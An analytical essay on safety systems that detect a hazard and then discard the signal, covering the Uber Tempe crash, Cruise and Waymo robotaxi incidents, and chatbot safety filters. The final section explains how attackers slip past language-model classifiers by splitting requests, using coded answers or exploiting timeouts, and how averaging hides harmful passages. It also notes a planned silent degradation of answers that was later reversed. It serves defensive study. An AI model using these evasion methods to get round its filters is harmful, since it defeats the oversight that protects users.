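Once the software predicted a collision, a separate set of rules determined how hard the car could brake. Uber capped braking at 7 m/s² (0.71 g), although police tests showed that the car could reach about 0.92 g on that road. Uber also capped jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, at 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and began action suppression.

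The one-second delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had some reason to fear needless hard braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those followed unnecessary braking, so the figure is only weak evidence for Uber's concern.

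After the delay, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the severity of an impact. The car therefore responded most weakly to the emergencies it recognised latest. The NTSB accepted that a momentary delay might be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected, but it objected to combining the delay with a design that did not brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

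Volvo's own emergency braking system might have helped, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for this. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so one system could easily have misread the other's signals. The brake module also couldn't prioritize between the two systems if both sent brake commands. Disabling Volvo's system removed a second detector rather than discarding a signal, since the system detected nothing while it was off. The loss still mattered because Volvo's system had its own rules for braking and did not depend on Uber's forecasts.

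In Volvo's simulations, the system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. The slower car gave Herzberg time to get clear in all but three versions of her walk, and in those three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a physical test with a standard 2017 XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This result makes the simulations' assumption of ideal sensors less worrying, though conditions are easier on a closed course than on a public road.

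### What earlier or harder braking would have changed

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what each rule cost. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and had about 22 m to go. If it had started braking at that moment, with the braking building up from zero at a jerk of j, its speed and distance after t seconds would have been

v = v₀ − ½jt²

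d = v₀t − jt³/6

With jerk j at Uber's limit of 5 m/s³, the car covers the 22 m in about 1.2 seconds, slows by less than 4 m/s, and hits Herzberg at about 35 mph. Including the gentle braking already under way for the turn lowers the impact speed to about 31 mph. The other cases below use the same method, with constant braking once deceleration reaches the cap.

| Braking starts | Braking allowed | Estimated result |
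|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Gradual slowdown only | Impact at 39 mph |
| 1.2 s before impact | 7 m/s², jerk of 5 m/s³ | Impact at about 35 mph |
| 1.2 s before impact | 7 m/s², jerk of 20 m/s³ | Impact at about 23 mph |
| 1.2 s before impact | 0.92 g, reached in 0.2 s | Impact at about 5 mph |
| 2.5 s before impact | 7 m/s², jerk of 5 m/s³ | Stops about 6 m short |

The jerk limit of 20 m/s³ is the one Uber adopted after the crash. An error of one metre in the distance could change the 5 mph figure to a complete stop or an impact at 11 mph. *Early leaks and reports* similarly concludes that full braking at the last detection might have meant only a gentle impact, but notes that this assumes an instant decision and instant brakes.

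The one-second delay explains little by itself. Stopping within 22 m requires a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², which is more than the software's cap of 7. If Uber had removed only the delay, the rule against braking just to soften a crash would still have applied, and the car would have sounded its alert and begun its gradual slowdown one second sooner. The delay matters more once the other rules are relaxed. With hard braking allowed and the higher jerk limit, the car would hit at 23 mph if it began braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, compared with about 39 mph if it began at 0.2 seconds.

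The earlier losses mattered more. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car had about 48 m to go and needed about 42 m to stop within Uber's original limits. With a correct forecast at that point, the situation would not have counted as an emergency, so neither the delay nor the rule about softening a crash would have applied. The last moment for such a stop was about 2.2 seconds before impact, one second before the software recognised the danger. By then the lidar had been detecting Herzberg for three seconds, during which she had walked nearly 5 m towards the car's lane.

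This estimate assumes that the planner would have acted on the forecast and braked as hard as it was allowed to. A real planner might have waited for more evidence, because many people who walk towards a traffic lane stop before entering it.

An automated vehicle can depend less on forecasts by braking for an object's position alone. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup braking system that uses its own lidar to monitor the strip of road the car is about to pass over. The system can order a stop once an object has been in that strip for a set number of scans, even before it has a reliable estimate of the object's speed. The repeated scans guard against noise, as Uber's delay was meant to guard against false alarms, but the system can order a stop without waiting for them if the object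 is close and blocks enough of the path.

Herzberg entered the car's path about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was 28 m away. Braking at 0.92 g would have needed about 23 m, so a monitor of this kind would have had roughly a quarter of a second to confirm what it had detected, which is tight but perhaps possible. The monitor deletes every lidar return from outside the strip, so it cannot detect a pedestrian who is still approaching the strip. Pan and colleagues have tested its braking decisions only in simulation.

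### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber also shortened the action suppression delay, checked the effect, and then removed action suppression entirely. The car could now brake to soften a crash, and braking could build up four times as fast. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had removed the two technical obstacles to this by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority.

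Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. According to the NTSB, the company reported that the new version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross into the car's path and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

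This is the best evidence that the car's sensors had collected enough information in time, but it is weaker evidence about which repair mattered. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, which the old one never did, so the test doesn't show what keeping her history would have achieved with the old labels, which kept changing. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, and a version tuned to pass that one case might brake needlessly in many others.

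Uber told investigators that removing action suppression, along with its other changes, had not increased false alarms or the hard braking they cause. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m from 25 mph, against 29 m from 45 mph, so at the lower speed the software has to forecast much less of the road ahead and has fewer chances to be wrong. Uber's statement suggests that better software can do without action suppression at low speed, but it doesn't show that the March 2018 software could have done so at 45 mph.

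### The operator and the company

In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB put the operator's inattention before any of these rules. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked down there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it.

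The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car was coming out of a curve when the radar first detected her, so even a careful driver might not have seen her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. That would probably still have been enough time. The estimate looks cautious because it assumes the driver would be braking fully about 2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 38 m away and needed only about 21 m to stop.

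According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), the operator said that Uber had told her to monitor the company's Slack messages continuously, while Uber said that this applied only when she was not driving. She also believed that an automatic braking system was running. The phone records suggest that the Slack instruction is not a full explanation, but her belief about the braking system deserves more weight, because someone who thinks the car will brake by itself has less reason to watch the road.

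Inattention was also predictable, because people are poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as the failures get rarer. This operator had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars.

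Action suppression made sense only if the operator would usually catch the hazards the software didn't act on. Uber could have checked this, because a camera in every car filmed the operator. But it seldom looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. Uber did know that operators could be distracted, because it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

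The NTSB traced the contributing failures at Uber, including its poor oversight of operators, to an inadequate safety culture. The self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. Fortune (2018) reported that a manager named Miller warned executives five days before the crash that a car was being damaged nearly every other day and that several backup drivers did not appear to have been properly vetted or trained. The company had little time to reform the test programme after this warning, but it could have paused testing.

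Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*). The NTSB does not assign blame, so its finding of probable cause was not meant to divide responsibility between the operator and the designers who relied on her.

Uber later made changes, but the NTSB's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), told a US Senate committee in his testimony *Highly Automated Vehicles* that the board remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other companies running similar tests.

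## Detections overruled by a rule, a cost or a person: robotaxis since 2023

The Tempe car had an operator behind the wheel. By 2023, Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, were carrying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In several of their best-documented failures, the car correctly stopped or began to stop, and then a rule or a person's answer set it moving again.

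### A pullover with a pedestrian under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against the light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for about a twentieth of a second, and dragged her 20 feet (6 m) while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

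Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined timelines from two sources. The software had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds. About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the software's forecasts for her and for a Nissan were consistent with a collision between the two. But the planner checked those forecasts only against the Cruise car's own route, so it did not respond to the predicted collision. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and within about a second the software could no longer track her reliably. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

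Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's crash. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that command would have been needed, which is a long time for a computer. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also argues that the car could have stopped. Exponent's conclusion is better supported for human drivers, who by its estimate take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

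After an impact, Cruise's software chose its response according to what the car had hit and where. It treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the unstable label did no harm at this stage. But it got the location wrong, because it relied on the object's track just before impact, when the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. It therefore recorded a collision on the car's side. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. Instead, the software chose to pull over and stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but Cruise's map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software rejected the spot and the car moved off.

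One of the car's cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, and only because the software interpreted the resistance of her body against the wheels as a malfunction. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Part of this failure was a missed hazard, because the software never detected that a person was under the car. But it had detected a collision with a possible pedestrian, which was reason enough to stay still. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

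The pullover rule was meant to keep stationary robotaxis from blocking traffic. Koopman describes earlier tension between Cruise and the city over cars that got in the way of emergency crews. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another vehicle, but when the car may have hit a pedestrian, it is worth blocking a lane for a few seconds to check. Remote workers had a video link to the car within five seconds of the impact, and Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval to move. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November because the software could pull over after a collision when it should have stayed put.

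People at Cruise then lost the same information again. In notes from an internal interview, one remote worker described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise had spoken to the remote workers until its own review weeks later. An engineer sent the first company-wide message about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators that day, but the briefers relied on a video to show it and did not mention it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

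### A utility pole with a low damage score

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
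2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

A damage score is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. Without something of the kind, a car would brake for every drifting plastic bag. Perception assigned the score, but the error took effect as a cost in planning, because the car had detected the pole and treated hitting it as doing little harm. In the terms used earlier for setting a threshold, p was already high enough, so more certainty that an object was in the way would not have helped. B, the harm a response would avert, was far too low.

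Waymo did not explain why the pole scored low. If perception mistook it for something soft, such as tall weeds, the system also failed to recognize part of the hazard. Waymo's repair partly covered both possibilities by changing how the software responds to poles and adding hard edges to its maps.

### Cars that stopped for a school bus and drove on

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus on 22 September 2025, then drove around its front, near children getting off, and continued down the road past the bus's stop arm.

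Waymo traced this kind of behaviour to a rule that its cars should keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that while a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and move it out of the way.

A software release in August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users intended to do, and the new predictions triggered the existing rule in a situation it didn't suit. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the defect, but it knew of 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

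In these cases, the software detected the bus and responded correctly, then abandoned the response because another rule outranked it. Waymo fixed this by ranking staying still for a school bus above getting out of the way. That should be more robust than only improving the predictions, because it works even when the software wrongly predicts that the bus driver wants to get past.

The update reached all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November 2025. By then, Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Waymo attributed fewer incidents to this defect. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests some of the incidents had another cause.

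### A wrong answer from a remote worker

An incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

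The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars but don't drive them. A fourth vehicle passed the bus before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

It is debatable whether a car that has to ask has registered the hazard. A question is a weaker signal than a detection. If Waymo's cars sent the same question about every parked bus and yellow van, it would carry almost no information. To judge how informative this question was, investigators would need to know how often the cars ask it when there are no active signals.

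But the car also stopped to ask, and did so before any other vehicle stopped, so its planner was already acting on the possibility that the signals were active. That is enough to count as registering the hazard. Stopping to ask was an adequate response while it lasted, but the worker's answer ended it too early, so this was a discarded signal.

The car's software could have treated the answer as one more piece of evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software puts the probability of active signals at 90 per cent. Suppose also that remote workers wrongly answer "No" for 2 per cent of buses with active signals and correctly answer "No" for 98 per cent of those without. The odds after a "No" are then

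(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.18

which is a probability of about 16 per cent. If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the probability exceeds about 1 per cent. Even an answer from someone who is right 98 per cent of the time should not have been enough to release the car. It could have asked a second person, or waited for the bus to leave.

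This calculation depends on the car's own estimate being well founded. If the software was unsure because it had a poor view, and the worker had a better one, the worker's answer should count for much more. What the worker could see also matters because a blurred or badly timed image would point to a failure in the hand-off. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause.

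Before the Austin incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the software or a remote worker decides that a car may proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 3 December 2025). The incident complicates Koopman's proposal for the Cruise crash, which was to require a person's approval before a car moves. This would have given Cruise's staff time to notice the pedestrian, but a person can also approve a move by mistake.

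### School-bus violations after the fix

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

The dates show that the fix was incomplete, or that the cars had other ways to make the same mistake. The January incident happened in one of these other ways, because no change in how the software ranks its rules would have corrected the worker's answer. The fix could still have sharply reduced the weekly rate of incidents, even if most of them came after it. The defect was on the road for about two months before Waymo finished replacing the software, while the later incidents had almost a year to accumulate.

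When Waymo announced the 2025 recall, it said its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone outside the company can be confident the next time it says a problem is solved. He suggests Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used school-bus tracking apps to route its cars away from the buses.

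### Flooded roads, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 are harder to classify, because a car that drives into a closed lane might have overruled what it detected or might never have recognized that the lane was closed.

| Events | What the cars did | Was the hazard registered? |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April 2026 | One car slowed but drove on | Yes, but the response was too weak |
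| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Drove past closure signs in six events | No, the cars did not recognise the signs |
| Closed lanes near San Francisco, May 2026 | Seven cars drove between cones into construction zones | Unsettled |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Entered closed lanes in 11 incidents | Unsettled |
| Officer directing traffic, recalled November 2026 | One car followed directions, then collided after losing sight of the officer | Probably, then lost |

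In the plainest example of a discarded signal, an unoccupied Waymo car came on 20 April 2026 to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles that could slow for such water on higher-speed roads without stopping.

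A planner that weighs the danger of water ahead against the risk of a rear-end collision from stopping on a fast road could easily settle on slowing down. That is reasonable for a puddle, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control. Waymo's report does not show whether the software rated deep water as unlikely or put too high a penalty on stopping, so either the threshold or the penalties could have caused it to discard the detection.

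On the day of the incident, Waymo stopped operating at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and map changes as a first remedy. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it told Waymo that the company still had to describe the final remedy.

The freeway cases began that same month. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes the Phoenix events to cars that did not recognise ramp-closure signs. Those were missed hazards, at least with respect to the signs. Seven cars entered construction zones near San Francisco on 18 May. Waymo says that the software either wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first would be a discarded signal and the second a missed hazard, but Waymo doesn't say how many cars each cause affected.

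The June remedy addressed both causes by improving recognition of construction zones and raising their priority relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, a mild response that suits an uncertain detection. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated incursions into active construction zones, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes.

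In one incident that contributed to the ban, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, attributes this to software that couldn't interpret an unfamiliar situation. This is plausible, because the car could have correctly detected every police vehicle and planned a path around them without recognising that together they had closed the road. The video alone can't rule out that the software recognised the roadblock but gave it too little weight.

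The second November recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. In the collision that led to it, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If so, the car registered and obeyed the instruction but stopped obeying it once it could no longer see the officer.

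The Cruise software had a similar weakness when it lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. A car that kept obeying an officer who had gone home would block the junction, so it shouldn't remember everything indefinitely. How long an instruction should last depends on why the car lost sight of the person who gave it. If a passing lorry blocks the view, the officer may still want the car to wait, but an officer who walks away probably doesn't. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

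### Waymo's crash record

These failures are a small part of Waymo's driving. By July 2025 its system had driven more than 100 million miles, and that autumn it was driving about two million a week. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or the closed-lane incidents. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

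Waymo can have a low crash rate and still have a poor record around school buses, because passing a bus illegally seldom causes a crash. At two million miles a week, the 12 citations linked to the 2025 defect amount to roughly one per 1.2 million miles, but the cars spend very few of those miles near a stopped school bus. Violations should instead be divided by the number of times a car met a stopped school bus, a figure NHTSA requested from Waymo in December 2025. The count of violations would still be incomplete. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car.

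Human drivers also break this law often, as when five other vehicles passed the Austin bus. But Koopman estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope figure, that Waymo's cars commit perhaps ten times as many school-bus violations as human drivers do. A reader replied to his post that cars that are much safer overall might still be worth accepting even if they are worse in a few rare situations.

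The reader's argument supports keeping robotaxis on the road in general. It is a weaker defence of running them near school buses before anyone has shown that the fix works, because Waymo could keep most of the safety benefit while withdrawing its cars only at the hours when children are boarding. If Waymo's cars really do crash less, withdrawing them would put some of its passengers at greater risk in whatever they rode in instead. It would also happen every weekday, while floods are rare. Still, Waymo was willing to restrict its service within a day of one empty car driving into floodwater.

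## From classifier score to action: filters around language models

A chatbot's filters can also detect a hazard and then let it through. They have to score every message while the user waits, and nearly all messages are harmless, so developers want filters that use little compute and rarely refuse. Both aims lead to designs in which one component passes only part of its evidence to the next.

### One request through a filter

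Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a program that copies saved passwords from other people's computers. Before the language model answers, an input classifier gives the request a harm score, say 0.72, and a category, such as malware. The operator's settings assign actions to categories, and if a category has no action, the signal is lost. Anthropic publishes a list of requests that the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 should block, including requests for malware. Fraud and scams that involve no malware are outside these classifiers' scope, and only some of the excluded topics have their own classifiers. If the user asked instead for an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, a classifier might give the request a high harm score, but the system might have no rule for acting on it.

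A blocking threshold of 0.8 would lose the signal too. Anthropic addresses this with what it calls a safety margin, setting the threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through with scores just below it.

The operator can send uncertain cases to a slower, more accurate model. This second model may wrongly dismiss a correct alarm, or it may not answer. If it times out and the software treats a missing answer as "harmless", the text goes through. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a related fault in an automated search for attacks on Google's Gemini models. The search began to produce extremely long prompts that crashed the servers, because the scoring rule counted a missing response as a successful attack. The researchers corrected the rule, but similar prompts could get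 past a live filter that lets text through after a timeout.

*HydroJEV* (2026) describes a safer rule, used in a system that screens water networks for cyberattacks and faults. The system never treats a failed first check as harmless and always sends it to a reviewer. A chatbot operator who copied this rule would have to accept delays or needless refusals during every outage.

A language model can also refuse to judge a text. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when asked to screen biological sequences, declined to engage with 83 per cent of the toxins and 38 per cent of the harmless sequences. Counting those refusals as alarms catches more toxins but blocks more legitimate work, while ignoring them discards a signal that was more than twice as common for toxins. Refusals are still weak evidence that the system detected the hazard, because the model may refuse without recognising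 the toxin.

If the request gets past the input checks, an output classifier scores the answer as the language model writes it. A finished password stealer is easier to recognise than a vague request for one, but the filter cannot take back text the user has already read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as stopped if the classifier raises an alarm at any point in the answer, and acknowledges that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

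An alarm can lead to a refusal, a warning, a log entry or nothing. A log entry is adequate only if somebody acts on it in time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a milder alternative to refusal in Claude Fable 5, where a weaker model answers the flagged request and the user is told. For requests about developing advanced language models, Anthropic had planned to make the answers less effective without telling the user. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and switched to the visible fallback. Telling users makes the filter easier to correct, since they can't report a false alarm they don't know about.

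The user could also spread the job over five mild requests, each scoring 0.3. A filter that scores each message separately and keeps no record cannot connect them, much as Uber's software lost a pedestrian's path by deleting her earlier positions. If no component ever connects the requests, the failure is closer to a missed hazard than to a discarded signal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on cases where typically no single message revealed the user's intent. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests.

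*SAFESHIELD* (2026) proposes passing each stage's decision to later stages in a shared record, which people could also use to investigate failures. The record would need to include the scores as well as the decisions.

### How averaging hides a short harmful passage

Many filters score a text token by token and then combine the results into one number, a step called pooling. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 10 score 0.95 and the other 990 score 0.02. The mean is

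(10 × 0.95 + 990 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.029

A completely harmless text would score 0.02, so almost any threshold that passes harmless texts would also pass this one. The averaging discarded the classifier's detection of the harmful passage.

Taking the maximum instead gives 0.95, but then a single wrongly scored token is enough to raise an alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and the errors are independent, the filter flags about 1 per cent of harmless texts of 1,000 tokens. It flags nearly all harmless texts of 900,000 tokens, about the length of a large codebase. Ordinary text can cause false alarms. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that their probe rated a question about picking up a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word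 "emergency".

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both faults. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on very long prompts that contained large amounts of code alongside the request.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
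|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Mean with learned weights | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum, 20 scoring rules | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest average in any short window | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The probe in the third row scores every token under 20 learned rules and adds up the highest score from each rule. A version with 10 rules flagged only 8 per cent of the long harmless prompts and missed 0.4 per cent of the attacks, so the 82 per cent is an extreme case.

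The window method averages the scores of ten neighbouring tokens at a time, with learned weights, and keeps the highest average. With equal weights, the example text still scores 0.95 if its ten harmful tokens are next to each other, while one wrongly flagged token in a harmless text raises the highest average only to 0.11. But if the ten harmful tokens were spread out, one in every hundred, the highest average would also be 0.11, and the filter would lose the signal again. The right window length depends on the length of the harmful passages, which attackers can change.

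Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, use a running average that needs only one stored number:

m_t = αs_t + (1 − α)m_{t−1}

Here s_t is the newest token's score, m_t is the updated average, and α sets how quickly old scores lose weight. The filter can update the average during the answer without storing earlier scores.

Their training method deals with another problem. Each training conversation has one label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful conversation and a harmless one can begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

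w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_k/τ)

where z_t is the smoothed raw score at token t, the sum runs over all tokens k in the conversation, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. The probe can rate the opening as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation costs it heavily. More attacks succeeded when they left out either the weighting or the smoothing.

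McKenzie and colleagues found a different ranking for a probe that detects conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. A plain mean did almost as well as learned weights and better overall than the maximum or the window. The difference probably comes from the task, since the stakes of a medical conversation depend on most of what the patient says, while a request for malware can fit in one line. Even so, the probe gave some harmful requests a lower score when they followed a harmless one, such as a request for a holiday itinerary.

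### What the cheap first stage passes on

Checking every message with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Developers therefore run a probe on everything and a slower classifier on the few cases the probe selects. The designs differ mainly in what happens to the probe's score after it selects those cases.

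*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which used one classifier for the user's input, another for the model's output, and no probe. Anthropic reports that the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues later found two weaknesses in classifying input and output separately. Attackers could get a request past the input classifier by scattering it in harmless-looking pieces. They could also have the model answer in coded language, which was hard to interpret without the question, and the output classifier did not receive the question.

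They replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. That is about half the rate, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The new classifier cost 50 per cent more to run, so they added a cheaper first stage.

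In the final version, a probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

These are raw scores, which are positive when harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives 3.0, the classifier gives −2.0 and blocking starts at zero. The combined score is 0.75, so the system blocks the answer. If the probe had passed on only a flag, the decision would have depended on the classifier's −2.0 alone, and the system would have let the answer through. The classifier can still outweigh the probe with a more negative score, such as −4.0, which puts the combined score just below zero.

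Anthropic tested this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. The system added about one fortieth as much computation as the single classifier.

The refusal rate was also far below the 0.38 per cent that Anthropic had reported for its first system, but the probe and the cascade explain little of that drop. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for comparison, it refused 0.073 per cent of real traffic, and a two-stage version without a probe refused 0.036 per cent. The final system refuses slightly more than the version without a probe, but it uses much less compute and, in their tests, resisted attacks better. All these figures include justified refusals, so the false refusal rates must be lower.

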